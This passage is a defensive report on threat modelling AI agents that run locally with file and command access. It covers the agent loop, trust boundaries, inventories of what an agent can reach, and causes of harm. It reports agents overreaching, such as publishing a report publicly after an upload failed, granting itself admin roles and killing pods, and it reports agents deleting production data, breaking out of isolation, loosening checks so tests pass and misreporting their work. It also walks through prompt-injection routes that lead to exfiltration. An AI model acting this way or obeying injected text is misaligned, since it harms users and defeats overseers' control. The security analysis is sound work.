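# Threat modelling and residual-risk disclosure for AI agents with local file and command access

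## What a local agent is and what the security terms mean

A local agent is an AI system that reads and writes files and runs commands on a user's own computer. Examples include Anthropic's Claude Code and Claude Cowork, OpenAI's Codex, Google's Gemini CLI, and Cursor. Programmers use them to find and fix bugs, but they can also do almost any work a person can do by typing commands, including writing documents and searching files, according to Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*.

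A local agent works with the access of the person who started it. If it misreads a request or somebody manipulates it, it can delete that person's files or send them to a stranger. Threat modelling, a long-standing practice in computer security, means writing down beforehand what to protect, what to protect it from, and which controls to use. Controls rarely remove all the risk. Residual-risk disclosure means telling the people who will bear the remaining risk what it is.

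### One turn of the loop

*Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026), a study of the source code of eleven coding agents, defines an agent as a model plus a harness. The model is the neural network that takes in text and produces text. The harness is the ordinary software around the model that offers it tools, runs its commands and applies permission rules. Harnesses vary widely. Mini-SWE-Agent, a research system, has about 100 lines of code and a single tool, a command shell, and its only safety controls are limits on cost and on the number of steps. Codex has written policy rules, a second model that reviews requests for approval, and a sandbox on three operating systems. A sandbox restricts what a running program can read, write or contact, and is enforced by the operating system or a virtual machine.

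Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, follows a request through Codex as it worked in January 2026. Suppose the user asks for an architecture diagram in the project's README, the file that describes the project to newcomers. With the permission check and the operating system's part filled in, one turn goes like this:

1. The harness assembles a prompt. It contains the list of available tools, standing instructions, a description of the permissions in force, the name of the current folder and finally the user's request. Messages carry a role label (system, developer, user or assistant, in falling order of priority).
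2. The model returns either a final answer or a tool call, which is a structured request that the harness do something. In this case it requests a command that displays the README.
3. The harness checks the tool call against its permission rules. It may run the command, refuse it, or show an approval prompt, a request that the user allow or refuse this one action. Some harnesses pass the decision to an automated reviewer, a model that allows or blocks proposed actions in place of the user.
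4. The operating system runs the command under the user's account, with whatever files and credentials that account can reach, unless a sandbox narrows the range.
5. The harness appends the command's output to the prompt and sends the whole of it, now longer, back to the model, which again returns an answer or a tool call.

The turn ends when the model stops requesting tools and writes a message to the user. By then it may have made hundreds of tool calls. Bolin notes that the main output is often the code the agent has written or changed on the machine, with the closing message only signalling that the work is over.

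The user's account sets a wide limit on what the agent can do. According to Anthropic's description of Claude Code as it stood on 23 November 2026, the agent can run any command the user could. The workspace, the folder in which the user started the agent, is a narrower but only partial limit. In Claude Code's Manual mode, the harness asks before its file tools read or write outside that folder, but a shell command the user approves can still write anywhere the account can, according to Anthropic's security documentation of 24 November 2026.

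A chatbot without tools only produces text, so its wrong answers mostly do damage when a person acts on them. A local agent runs commands itself, and a wrong command has already run by the time anyone reads about it. Ordinary programs also act, but their developers decided in advance which operations they perform and under what conditions. A word processor, for example, works the same way whichever letter is opened. Everything a local agent reads feeds into its choice of next action, including error messages, comments in source files and web pages written by strangers.

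### Prompt injection

Prompt injection is text in material an agent reads that steers the agent to act against its user's wishes. In a harmless example from The Record, a cybersecurity news site, a job applicant hides a line in a CV that tells the screening system to approve the candidate for interview. If a recruiter asks a local agent to sort a folder containing that CV, the recruiter wants the agent to treat the hidden line as part of the document, and perhaps to mention it. The agent may follow the line and move the CV into the folder for interviews. The applicant can cause this without touching the recruiter's computer or exploiting a bug in any program on it.

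Older technology had a similar weakness, and engineers fixed it. Telephone networks once carried control signals on the same channel as voices, so a caller could influence the switch by whistling. Schneier on Security's *LLMs’ Data-Control Path Insecurity* (2024) recounts how AT&T fixed this by redesigning the switch to carry commands on a separate channel, which became standard in the 1980s. Databases suffered from SQL injection, in which text that an attacker types into a form becomes part of a command to the database. Parameterised queries prevent this by sending the command and the user's text separately. Computer Weekly's *NCSC warns of confusion over true nature of AI prompt injection* explains that the database engine then cannot interpret the text as an instruction, whatever it contains.

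A language model receives its prompt through a single channel, as one sequence of tokens (fragments of text coded as numbers), and predicts which token comes next. In a passage that appears in ITPro's *NCSC issues urgent warning over growing AI prompt injection risks*, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) says "there is only ever 'next token'". The role labels in a Codex prompt are part of the same sequence. Training can teach a model to give them weight, but NCSC's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* (December 2025) describes such training, along with labelling and detection, as an attempt to overlay a distinction on a technology that does not inherently make it. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (2026) traces successful injections to models misjudging which role a piece of text came from.

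It is unclear how permanent this is. The NCSC judges that prompt injection may never be fully mitigated in the way SQL injection can be, but this is an unproven expert opinion about how current models work. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) lists designs under study, including separate typed regions of the prompt and external policy software that decides which content may authorise an action. It concludes that the labels and delimiters now in use are good engineering practice but "do not create a hard security boundary".

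The NCSC would rather have defenders think of the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". *From Attack Surface to Defense Architecture* (Hegelich, Sarhan et al., 2026) takes the idea of a confused deputy from a 1988 article by Hardy about a program that acts for two parties, holds authority from each, and cannot keep the two authorities apart. In the CV example, the parties are the recruiter and the applicant. If nobody can guarantee that the model will never be confused, it makes sense to limit what it can do when it is.

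### Threat models and boundaries

A threat model is a written account of what needs protection, from what, by which controls and under which assumptions. The assumptions are the part that readers most easily miss. Goel (2026), in *Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents*, sets out a compact example for agents that run on cloud servers. Goel assumes that:

- the agent is benign but fallible, so that it can misread a request with no attacker present;
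- attackers can influence the agent through the material it reads, but cannot alter its code or the infrastructure;
- the underlying systems work as their designers intended;
- the risk comes from agents that hold more authority than their tasks need.

Goel also leaves tampering during training and attacks on hardware out of scope.

Hegelich and colleagues argue that many of the most severe failures in coding agents are classical software faults, such as path traversal, where a file name leads the program outside the folder it should have stayed in. (The lead author works for a company, Evercursion, and the paper promotes its own design, but the faults it lists are well known.) Goel's threat model sets such faults aside by assuming that the underlying systems work, while Hegelich and colleagues build theirs around them. Both choices are legitimate, but a product that is safe under one model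 may be unsafe under the other, so a safety claim means little unless it states its assumptions.

In a threat model, a trust boundary is a line across which data or commands pass between parts that deserve different degrees of trust. A security boundary is a limit the vendor undertakes to enforce, so a breach counts as a flaw to fix. Microsoft draws the distinction in its *Security Servicing Criteria for Windows*, last revised in May 2026. By default, Microsoft issues a security update for a reported vulnerability only if it defeats the purpose of a security boundary or security feature and is severe enough. Microsoft lists the separation between two user accounts as a security boundary, but it classes User Account Control, the dialog that asks for consent before a program changes the whole system, as defence in depth. This means that User Account Control helps, but Microsoft does not by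 default issue a security update when someone gets around it.

Shostack + Friends Blog's *Why do we call them trust boundaries?* objects to this usage, in which a boundary exists only once a company commits to defending it. It argues that companies should commit to every trust boundary they define and publicly abandon those that prove no good. The post says Microsoft stopped treating User Account Control as a boundary before it shipped, because an internal team had shown that it was indefensible.

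In a local agent, the line between the user's request and the contents of a file is a trust boundary, possibly the most important one in the system. Models do not reliably separate instructions from data, so no vendor can promise to enforce this boundary inside the model. The boundary between Windows accounts is a security boundary, but it helps little here because the agent runs as the user, on the same side as the user's documents and passwords. Vendors' wording can also mislead. Anthropic calls the workspace limit in Claude Code the "working directory boundary" and explains in the next sentence that it is a permission prompt.

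### Residual risk and accepted risk

The glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines *residual risk* as the "portion of risk remaining after security measures have been applied". For local agents, it helps to define it slightly more strictly, as the risk that remains once the controls are in place and working as configured. If an automated reviewer is working as configured and still lets some dangerous actions through, those misses are part of the residual risk. A bug that lets a program escape its sandbox is instead a flaw that the vendor should fix.

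Some residual risk is almost unavoidable. In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), Saltzer and Schroeder observed that security is a negative requirement, meaning that the designer has to prevent all unauthorised use and could prove success only by showing that they had anticipated every possible threat.

Accepted risk is residual risk that a named party has decided to bear. The nearest standard term is "acceptable risk", which *Appendix C Glossary of Terms*, quoting NIST, defines as a level of residual risk considered reasonable for a specific system. That definition does not identify who judged the level reasonable. With a local agent, who accepts the risk matters as much as its level, because the vendor may choose a default setting, an employer may leave it unchanged, and an employee may lose the files.

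### Least privilege and default denial

Saltzer and Schroeder offered eight design principles, which they called warnings rather than absolute rules. Least privilege requires every program and every user to operate with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". This limits the damage from an accident and reduces the number of programs to examine when something goes wrong. Default denial, which they call "fail-safe defaults", means the system refuses access unless a rule permits it. They argue that an error in a list of permissions tends to block something legitimate, so somebody soon complains, while an error in a list of prohibitions tends to let something through, which may go unnoticed in normal use.

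Least privilege is hard to apply to an agent because nobody knows in advance exactly what access a request such as "fix the failing tests" will need. In a small experiment by Goel, an agent built on OpenAI's GPT-5.1 with five tools used the command shell in four of ten runs for work that the file tools could have done. Many coding tasks depend on the shell, which makes it hard to apply the textbook answer of withholding it. Goel concedes that it is difficult to constrain an agent's authority without defeating the agent's purpose.

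Hegelich and colleagues complain that coding agents routinely invert the principle of default denial, since after installation they inherit access to files, credentials and the network. This is true at the level of the operating system but less true of the harness. In Claude Code's Manual mode, as documented on 24 November 2026, a command that matches no rule needs approval, which is default denial. Claude Code also lets users forbid particular commands, but these rules match the command as written. Anthropic refers users to the sandbox for network limits that do not depend on a command's wording.

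### Fixed limits and probabilities

Saltzer and Schroeder also called for complete mediation, which means checking every access to every object. A harness cannot do this alone because it receives only the proposed command, and the program that command starts may open many files and launch other programs. The operating system handles each of those accesses.

Operating-system limits therefore give the firmest assurance. If a sandbox blocks egress (network traffic leaving the computer or the sandbox), a command inside it cannot send files out, even if a malicious document has misled the model. The limit works without relying on anyone's judgement at the time, but it requires correct configuration and sound code, and it covers only what runs inside the sandbox. Bolin states that in January 2026 the Codex sandbox applied to the shell tool that Codex provides and not to tools from outside servers.

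A control that relies on the judgement of a person or a model stops a dangerous action only with some probability. A user who has answered many approval prompts may stop reading them, and an automated reviewer can misjudge an action. The usual measure is the miss rate, the share of dangerous actions in a test that a control lets through. It should be reported with the share of harmless actions that the control blocks. Hegelich and colleagues tested several controls on 252 constructed cases. A small local model acting as reviewer missed none of the attacks, but it also refused 98.3% of the harmless work. Text-matching rules refused no harmless work but missed about 56% of the attacks. The reviewer was far weaker than a frontier model, so its score is weak evidence about commercial products. The text-matching result generalises better. A rule that examines the wording of a command and not its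 effects can give the same answer every time and still miss most attacks.

Training the model also gives probabilistic protection. A developer can train a model to ignore instructions in documents and avoid destructive commands, then report an attack success rate, the share of attack attempts in a test that reach their goal. This protection applies wherever the model works, including places a sandbox doesn't cover. But prompt injection acts on this trained behaviour, and a low success rate for past attacks is weak evidence of how the model will fare against an attacker who adapts.

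Anyone who deploys, sells or assesses a local agent has three questions to answer. What should the threat model cover, given everything the agent can reach and every way harm could arise? What should the vendor or deployer disclose about the remaining risk, and to whom? Do the claims match the product as delivered and the test results?

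## Recording what the agent can reach

A threat model for a local agent starts from an inventory, a list of everything the agent can reach and every program that acts for it. One inventory covers one agent on one machine, under one user account and one set of settings, because a change in any of these can change the entries. The procedure is:

1. Note the agent's version, the operating system, the user account and the settings in force.
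2. List the assets, meaning whatever somebody would be sorry to see stolen, altered or destroyed.
3. List every component that acts for the agent.
4. For each component, record whose authority it runs with, what it can read, write and contact, and what starts it.
5. Take each credential (a password, key or token that proves identity to another system) that any component can read, and find out which systems accept it. Add those systems to the assets, and repeat until nothing new turns up.
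6. Mark the trust boundaries, then test the entries on the machine itself.

Testing matters because vendors document the default settings, which somebody may have changed. In Codex, the `/status` command displays the folders that count as the workspace. In October 2026, Anthropic advised users to test Claude Code's sandbox by asking the agent to run the test commands. A command that the user types into the session usually runs outside the sandbox, so it doesn't test the sandbox.

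### Assets

Developers tend to think of source code and credentials first. Personal files also belong on the list, since the account that runs the agent may hold tax returns and family photographs. Build and deployment rights, such as the right to merge a change, start a build or publish a package, are easier to miss because they are not files. Other people's systems, such as a colleague's test server or a customer's database, need their own entry because their owners may not know that the agent exists.

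The agent also creates assets. Codex keeps an "auth cache", which OpenAI defines as locally stored login credentials that Codex reuses. According to Anthropic's *Data usage* as of May 2026, Claude Code keeps plain-text transcripts of its sessions in the user's home folder for 30 days by default.

### Components on the user's computer

The inventory entry for shell commands has to cover child processes, meaning every program a command starts, directly or through another program. One approved test run may launch a compiler, a package installer and many third-party scripts.

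The built-in file tools need a separate entry because they work inside the harness, where limits on shell commands may not apply. The University of Vermont's *Claude Code Permissions Sandboxing*, a page for the university's own users, notes in its August 2026 entry that the sandbox's file rules govern shell commands and their child processes but not the built-in Read tool. Someone who blocks the SSH folder only in the sandbox settings would therefore be wrong to record it as unreadable, because the Read tool follows the permission rules, which must block the folder separately.

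Hooks are commands that the harness runs automatically at set moments, such as after each edit. Extensions can add other background programs. According to Anthropic, as of October 2026 Claude Code ran hooks, local tool servers and the command that fills in the status line with the user's full access, even with the sandbox on. These components are easy to overlook because they can run without the model requesting them.

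The entry for what starts a component may include triggers that are easy to miss. A repository may contain its own settings and hooks, which the developer downloads with it. According to OpenAI's *Advanced Configuration*, Codex ignores a project's configuration, hooks and rules until the user marks the project as trusted. The user's decision to trust the folder therefore belongs in the inventory as part of what starts those hooks. The Codex app can also run scheduled tasks, which may start when nobody is at the keyboard.

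### The Model Context Protocol

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard for connecting models to outside tools and data. The Agentic AI Foundation, a Linux Foundation project, describes it as one shared contract that replaces a custom integration for every tool. The host is the application the user runs, such as Cursor or Claude Desktop. MCP clients inside the host connect to MCP servers, which are programs that offer the model tools for tasks such as searching a team's tickets or querying a database.

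Many MCP servers run on the user's own computer. With the stdio transport, the client launches the server as a subprocess, and the two exchange messages over standard input and output. The Model Context Protocol's *Security Policy* warns that both might run with equivalent privilege, and that a malicious server "already has arbitrary code execution by virtue of being run". Installing a local MCP server is therefore much like installing any other program. Unless the deployer has confined the server, its entry should list the user's full authority, even if the server advertises only a few tools.

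A trust boundary separates the harness from a local MCP server, but the MCP project does not commit to enforcing it. The project's policy states that the stdio transport "is not a sandbox" and leaves whoever deploys the server to isolate it with reduced privileges.

Local and remote servers also get credentials differently. IntuitionLabs, a consultancy, quotes the MCP specification to show that local stdio servers take credentials from the local system, such as an environment variable or the operating system's keychain. A remote server may require a token from the client, but authorisation is optional in the protocol, so the inventory should record whether the server checks identity. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Model Context Protocol Security* (2026) refers to several critical vulnerabilities and to data leaks that have already occurred in MCP and agent deployments.

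Where a connection starts also matters. For agents on OpenAI's platform, OpenAI's *Sandbox security* distinguishes MCP connections that start in the customer's environment from those that start at OpenAI's service. A firewall around the customer's environment can't restrict connections that start at OpenAI's service.

### Browsers and the model provider

The Codex app can operate its built-in browser, and an MCP server can drive a separate one. Mohiuddin notes in an individual draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force that browser-automation servers may run with access to a local browser profile. A profile usually holds the cookies that keep a person signed in, so the agent may be able to act on every site where its user has an open session. Claude Code's computer-use feature works on the user's actual desktop, with a permission prompt for each application.

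The remote model provider is a component as well, since it receives what the agent reads.

### How authority passes on

A cloud token is a short string stored in a file, and any program that can read the file can copy the token. Unless the token is tied to a particular device or network, the cloud provider accepts it from anyone. An agent with permission to read one file in a home folder may therefore be able to replace a production service. This is called transitive authority, and it is why a record of what the agent can reach should include the systems that accept each credential.

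A sandbox may still let an agent read credential files. In June 2026, Anthropic's *Configure the sandboxed Bash tool* listed Amazon cloud credentials and SSH keys in the home folder among the files that sandboxed commands could read by default. Using a stolen token also requires network access, which a different component may provide. For example, a shell command can print the token into the model's prompt, and the model can then include it in a request to a web tool. Unless something tracks data between components, it is prudent to assume that one component can send out anything another can read.

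Automated build systems extend an agent's authority further. Goel describes a sandboxed agent that triggers a pipeline for building and deploying software, which runs with production credentials that the agent never held. In Goel's experiment, the agent behaved unsafely in all ten unprotected runs of each of two scenarios, one with secrets in environment variables and one where pipeline scripts leaked secrets. Goel built the scenarios to exhibit these risks, so the results indicate that such transfers of authority happen readily under those conditions but are weak evidence of how often they happen in ordinary work.

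Permission to write files can also let an agent run programs. OpenAI's *Permissions* (July 2026) advises care with writes to build steps, shell startup files and shared directories, because later tools or users may execute those files outside the sandbox. Claude Code's sandbox blocks changes to the harness's own settings because a command that could edit them could add a hook and escape the limits on its next run.

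Hegelich and colleagues, citing Binance's security team, describe a costly attack on the cryptocurrency exchange. In October 2026, attackers who had compromised a developer's machine used an internal AI tool to reach two more engineers. They obtained a token for deploying containers and used it to reach the service that signs transactions, so permission to deploy software also let them move money.

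### An example laptop

In a constructed example, the workspace on a developer's laptop holds a private repository. The home folder holds an SSH key, which lets the developer push code to the company's Git host, and a production cloud token, which can be used to replace the company's running service and read its customer records. The agent reads 50 outside documents a day (web pages, tickets and the documentation of downloaded packages) on 220 days a year, for a total of 11,000 documents a year. An estimate of annual risk can start from this exposure.

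The developer runs Claude Code on a Mac in Manual mode with the sandbox off, which was the default in October 2026. A hook reformats each file after an edit. One local MCP server connects to the team's issue tracker, another drives the developer's everyday browser, and neither is confined.

| Component | Authority | Can read | Can write | Can contact | What starts it | Trust boundaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
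| Shell commands and child processes | Developer's account | All the account's files, including the key and token | All files the account can change | Any host, and services on the laptop | Model's request, then approval or an allow rule; read-only commands need no prompt | Outside text, action, added code, remote account |
| Built-in file tools | Developer's account, under permission rules | Workspace; other files after a prompt | Files the developer approves | Nothing directly | Model's request | Outside text, action |
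| Web tool | Developer's account, under permission rules | Web pages | Nothing on disk | Permitted sites; Anthropic's address check | Model's request | Outside text, action |
| Formatting hook | Developer's account | All the account's files | All files the account can change | Any host | Harness, after each edit | Added code |
| Issue-tracker MCP server | Developer's account and a tracker token | All the account's files; tickets | All files the account can change; tickets | Tracker, and any other host | Harness launches it; model requests its tools | Outside text, action, added code, remote account |
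| Browser MCP server | Developer's account and signed-in sessions | All the account's files; any page the developer can open | All the account's files; web accounts | Any site | Harness launches it; model requests its tools | Outside text, action, added code, remote account |
| Model provider | Anthropic's own | Prompts, files the agent has read, command output | Nothing directly; its replies request actions | Outside the developer's control | Each step of the agent's loop | Provider |

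The boundaries in the last column are:

- Outside text: other people's writing enters the prompt beside the developer's request.
- Action: a request from the model becomes an operation on the laptop. The approval prompts of Manual mode sit here.
- Added code: control passes to a program that somebody else wrote and that runs as the developer.
- Remote account: another system accepts the developer's key, token or browser session.
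- Provider: data leaves the laptop for the company that runs the model.

The shell commands, the hook and the two MCP servers all run as the developer, so the operating system gives them the same permissions. A malicious update to the formatter could expose the cloud token, and so could a shell command that the agent was misled into running.

The agent can also reach production in two ways. It can use the cloud token directly, or it can push a change with the SSH key if the company's pipeline deploys whatever reaches the main branch. Deleting the token from the home folder would leave the second route open, unless the Git host requires another person to review each change.

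### Common omissions

Some agents can write to temporary folders, though people often record the workspace as the only folder an agent can write to. Codex's workspace also includes temporary directories such as `/tmp`, which other programs use, according to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* (May 2026). When Claude Code's sandbox is on, commands can write to a temporary folder that belongs to the user.

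A project's Git directory can also lie outside the workspace. Git allows several working folders, called linked worktrees, to share one `.git` directory, which holds the project's history and branches. If the workspace is a linked worktree, Claude Code's sandbox permits writes to the shared directory so that commits work, but protects the hooks and configuration inside. An agent that seems confined to one folder may therefore be able to alter branches that the developer uses in another. As of May 2026, the default Codex sandbox made `.git` read-only, even when the directory lay outside the workspace.

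Environment variables are named values that a program normally passes on to the programs it starts. If a token is stored in an environment variable in the developer's terminal, the harness inherits it at launch and may pass it to shell commands, hooks and local MCP servers. In October 2026 Claude Code's sandbox had no built-in list of credentials to withhold, so it protected only the files and variables the user had named. Moving a token into a secrets manager does not help if the manager then places it in the agent's environment. OpenAI points out that code the agent has written can still read it there.

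Databases, debuggers and test servers often listen on localhost, the address a computer uses for itself. Some require no password because only local programs can connect, but those include the agent's commands. The Codex and Claude Code sandboxes both restrict these connections by default, but the example laptop has no sandbox turned on. Docker, which runs software in containers, deserves its own line if it is installed, because Anthropic warns that access to its control socket effectively gives access to the whole host system.

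People often fail to record data sent to the model provider because sending it is part of the agent's normal operation. Anthropic stated in November 2026 that Claude Code sends prompts and the files it reads to the provider with or without a sandbox. If the agent on the example laptop opens the file with the cloud token, a copy goes to Anthropic, and another probably stays in the plain-text transcript in the home folder. Under its May 2026 terms, Anthropic kept commercial customers' data for 30 days as standard. It kept consumers' data for 30 days, or for five years if they allowed Anthropic to use it to improve models. The provider's entry should therefore include the company, account type and retention period.

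## Listing the causes of harm and the routes they take

After an inventory of what could be harmed, the next step is to list the causes of harm and the routes they take. A cause is the reason a dangerous action happens, such as a malicious web page or a careless setting. A route is the series of steps from the point of entry to the damage. Causes and routes need separate lists because one kind of damage can have several causes, and a control that stops one cause may not stop another. A deleted database looks the same whether a stranger's instructions or the agent's own error led to the deletion. *V3AST-Bench* (Feng, Xiong and colleagues, 2026), a safety test for coding agents, separates the source of an attack from the type of harm for this reason, although it covers only attacks.

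Most of what can go wrong with a local agent has one of five causes: malicious text in material the agent reads, malicious code in dependencies or extensions, mistakes, overreach (the agent exceeding its task with no attacker involved) and unsafe settings.

### Hostile text

Any text that a stranger can write and the agent can read is a possible entry point for prompt injection. NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* lists malicious repositories, pull requests, Git histories, replies from MCP servers, and the instruction files, such as `CLAUDE.md`, that a project uses to guide agents. Instruction files deserve particular care because their purpose is to instruct the model, so an attacker who adds a line to one doesn't need to trick the model into treating data as an instruction. Gumbley and Ryan, in *Coding Assistants Threaten the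 Software Supply Chain*, recommend vetting these files and MCP servers as carefully as program libraries.

PromptArmor, a security firm, demonstrated in 2025 that a poisoned web page could lead the agent in Google's Antigravity coding program to collect credentials and code and send them to an outside site. The agent failed to keep outside text separate from the user's request. The demonstration is evidence that the route existed, but not that criminals had used it. Simon Willison, the programmer who coined the term "prompt injection", recounts the case in *21 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”*.

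When an attack consists of ordinary sentences, a malware scanner finds nothing. Pinning dependencies to known versions doesn't help, because no program has changed. Passwords and file permissions don't stop the attack, because the agent acts with the user's rights. Limits on the agent's actions, such as a sandbox that blocks outbound network traffic, still work.

### Hostile code

Hostile code is a program that does harm when it runs. If the same harm would still happen when a person typed the command with no model involved, the cause is hostile code rather than hostile text.

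In July 2025, an attacker got malicious code into an official release of Amazon Q Developer, a coding assistant for the Visual Studio Code editor. According to AWS's *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025), a token in the build system had broader permissions than it should have. The attacker used it to add code to the extension's public repository, and the release process automatically included that code in version 1.84.0. The boundary that failed was therefore the one between the public repository and the company's releases. AWS revoked the token, removed the code, withdrew the version and released 1.85.0. It found that the malicious code had reached users but could not run because it contained a syntax error.

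Training a model to resist prompt injection does nothing against hostile code, which can do harm without persuading the model. Checking the wording of commands doesn't help much either. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to clear out old build files and recompile. The agent proposes the same command in two projects. One project's Makefile (a file of build instructions) deletes only build output, while the other's deletes the source code and the repository's history. A reviewer who sees only the command cannot tell the projects apart.

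Wu and colleagues also tested six existing approval systems on 102 tasks in which a harmless-looking tool deleted or overwrote a protected file. Harm occurred in 35.3% to 94.1% of the tasks, depending on the system. These percentages are a poor guide to everyday use because the researchers built the tasks to expose the weakness and were comparing the systems with their own design. The results do confirm that command-checking misses a large class of harmful actions.

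Operating-system limits still apply to hostile code that a sandboxed command starts. If the code comes from an extension that runs outside the sandbox, those limits may not apply, and the code may run without an approval prompt.

### Honest mistakes

An agent makes an honest mistake when it tries to do what the user asked but gets something wrong, such as which folder or database to use, or what the request meant.

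In the best-known case, cited by Feng and colleagues, the online programming service Replit acknowledged in 2025 that an agent working in development had deleted data from a production database. Sotiropoulos (2026) says in a set of slides, *Agentic Security*, that the agent invented a maintenance task for itself. The deletion was a mistake if the agent confused the production database with the development one, but overreach if it invented the task. Replit's acknowledgement is firmer evidence than the slides, though it doesn't establish why the agent acted. In either case, the separation between development and production failed. Replit's agent runs on the company's servers, but a local agent that can reach production credentials could do the same damage.

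Defences against attackers do not help when an agent causes harm by mistake, because there is no injected text to detect and no malicious package to block. A sandbox blocks only actions outside its limits, and most coding agents need to write to the workspace, so a mistaken deletion there goes through. An approval prompt may also fail, because a user who wrote an ambiguous request can easily read the proposed command in the same mistaken way. Backups that the agent cannot reach and separate credentials for production offer better protection.

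### Overreach

In overreach, the agent pursues the user's goal by means the user didn't authorise. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes three actions that its automated reviewer stopped inside the company:

- An upload to an internal drive failed, and Claude tried to publish the same report on a public code-sharing site.
- In a long session, Claude attempted to kill processes across about two thousand pods (groups of containers that run together). It had also queued deletions that would have shut down hundreds of graphics processors in the middle of training jobs.
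- An employee asked for read-only access to billing, and Claude chose a cloud role with full administrative control.

Anthropic says Claude then found a safer way or consulted the user in each case. The company chose these examples to promote its reviewer, and they don't indicate how many similar actions the reviewer missed. They still show capable agents overreaching in ordinary work with no attacker present.

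Filters on incoming text don't prevent overreach or mistakes. Account permissions may not prevent overreach either. Anthropic credits the reviewer with stopping all three actions, which suggests that the accounts might have allowed them. A human employee might have reported the failed upload and waited, but an agent may treat an error or a refusal as an obstacle and look for a way around it. Blocking one command is therefore weak protection if other commands have the same effect. Narrower credentials help, and so does a reviewer that compares each action with the original request.

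### Unsafe settings

Users and administrators can switch off the controls that protect against the other causes of harm. Anthropic reports that in June 2026, 5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had a rule allowing any shell command. Another 43% allowed any command for an interpreter such as Python. This rule looks narrower but permits almost as much, because an interpreter runs any program it is given. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that bypasses permission prompts.

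Hegelich and colleagues, citing a report by Elliott, describe a case from late 2026 in which a defence contractor connected a personal coding agent with administrative credentials to the Pentagon's unclassified network. The agent ran for two months without supervision and sent login credentials, passwords and a map of the network to an outside website. On this account, the contractor had already given the agent access, so nobody had to break into the network.

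An unsafe setting can also allow someone else's attack to succeed. AWS's *CVE-2026-12957 and CVE-2026-12958* (2026) discloses a flaw in the software behind Amazon Q's editor plugins. Commands in a malicious project's configuration files could run automatically, but only after the user chose to trust the project. AWS described this as improper enforcement of a trust boundary and listed versions before 1.65.0 as affected.

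A control does not protect a session in which the user has turned it off, however well it performed in tests. Controls that the user cannot change stay in force, such as a Git host's rule that another person must review each change. Organisations can also fix settings centrally, but the administrator's choice, safe or unsafe, then applies to everyone those settings cover. For example, Anthropic mentions that Garner Health, a customer, used central settings to make auto mode the default for all 550 of its employees.

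### From entry to effect

Tracing a route means starting at an entry point in the inventory and following each step until something is lost. On the example laptop, with its private repository, SSH key and production cloud token, routes to five kinds of effect might run as follows:

| Effect | Cause and entry | Steps | Where to cut the route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Hostile text in a ticket | The agent reads the cloud token and includes it in a web request | Keep the token out of the agent's reach |
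| Alteration | Overreach while fixing a failing test | The agent loosens a security check so that the test passes, and the change reaches production | Require another person's review at the Git host |
| Destruction | Mistaken path in a clean-up command | The command deletes work that the developer has not committed | Keep backups that the agent cannot change |
| Harm to third parties | Hostile code in an update to the formatter | The hook runs it, it adds code to the company's product, and customers install the product | Confine the hook and review each release |
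| Delayed effect | Hostile text in a package's documentation | The agent writes to a file that another program runs next week | Block writes to files that run automatically |

An agent's transcript may not show the harmful effects of its actions. Feng and colleagues describe a malicious package that sends credentials out during installation. The transcript may contain only the installation command and a success message, while the receiving server's log shows that the credentials arrived. Anyone testing a route to disclosure should therefore monitor network traffic as well as the transcript.

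Besides damaged files, alteration includes weakened security controls and false reports about what the agent did, which are two of the nine harm types that Feng and colleagues test. A false report may change nothing on the disk, but if the agent says it ran the tests when it didn't, the developer may release faulty code.

Gumbley and Ryan explain that developers work with elevated privileges and feed components from many sources into production systems, so a compromise on one laptop can reach everyone who uses the product. An agent can also harm outsiders directly. Feng and colleagues recount that in July 2026, agents in OpenAI's internal cybersecurity tests broke out of their isolation and ran unauthorised code on the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Those agents were not local, but the case shows why a threat model should include the owners of other systems,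 even if they have never heard of the agent.

Delayed effects are the easiest to miss because they occur after the agent has finished. Shell startup files run when the user opens a terminal, and Git hooks run when the user commits a change. NVIDIA warns that a malicious hook configuration in a shared repository can affect everyone who clones the repository. Hegelich and colleagues describe workspace poisoning, in which an attacker plants instructions or files that later sessions will trust. An approval prompt for the original write may look like a request to edit one small file.

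Threat modellers can find these routes by asking, for each place the inventory marks as writable, which program will later read or run what is there and with whose authority. Wu and colleagues tell their reviewing model to look for the same thing, behaviour that a command sets up for a later install, build, commit or startup.

### STRIDE

Several planning aids can help complete these lists. The oldest is STRIDE, which engineers at Microsoft devised in the late 1990s. The letters stand for spoofing (pretending to be someone else), tampering, repudiation (being able to deny an action), information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege. The assessor takes each component or data flow and asks whether any of the six could happen there.

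For the example laptop's issue-tracker server, the answers might be:

- Spoofing: a stranger writes a ticket that appears to come from the developer's manager.
- Tampering: a malicious update replaces the server's code.
- Repudiation: the agent changes a ticket under the developer's name, so the log cannot show which of them made the change.
- Information disclosure: the server reads the cloud token and sends it elsewhere.
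- Denial of service: the server fills the disk.
- Elevation of privilege: a person with permission only to file tickets steers an agent that has all the developer's permissions.

STRIDE works well here because it makes the assessor examine dull components and unglamorous harms. Most advice about agents has no counterpart to repudiation, for example. However, STRIDE's six questions are framed around an attacker. A mistaken deletion counts as tampering or denial of service only if the assessor reads those terms as effects, without assuming malice. This reading is worth applying to every component.

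The result also depends on the level of detail. Hegelich and colleagues assign STRIDE categories to six groups of attacks on coding agents, and argue that many of the underlying faults lie below the tool calls that product interfaces show. An assessor who applies STRIDE only to the agent's advertised tools would miss a file link that changes between the permission check and the write.

### The OWASP list

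OWASP, a non-profit organisation known for its lists of common software weaknesses, published a list for AI agents in December 2025. OWASP credits more than 100 contributors. In *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025), the project's leaders attach a known incident or exploit to most of the ten entries. The entries can be matched to the five causes, using the definitions in Sotiropoulos's slides:

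| Entry | What it covers | Closest cause |
|---|---|---|
| ASI01 Agent goal hijack | Outside text changes what the agent is trying to do | Hostile text |
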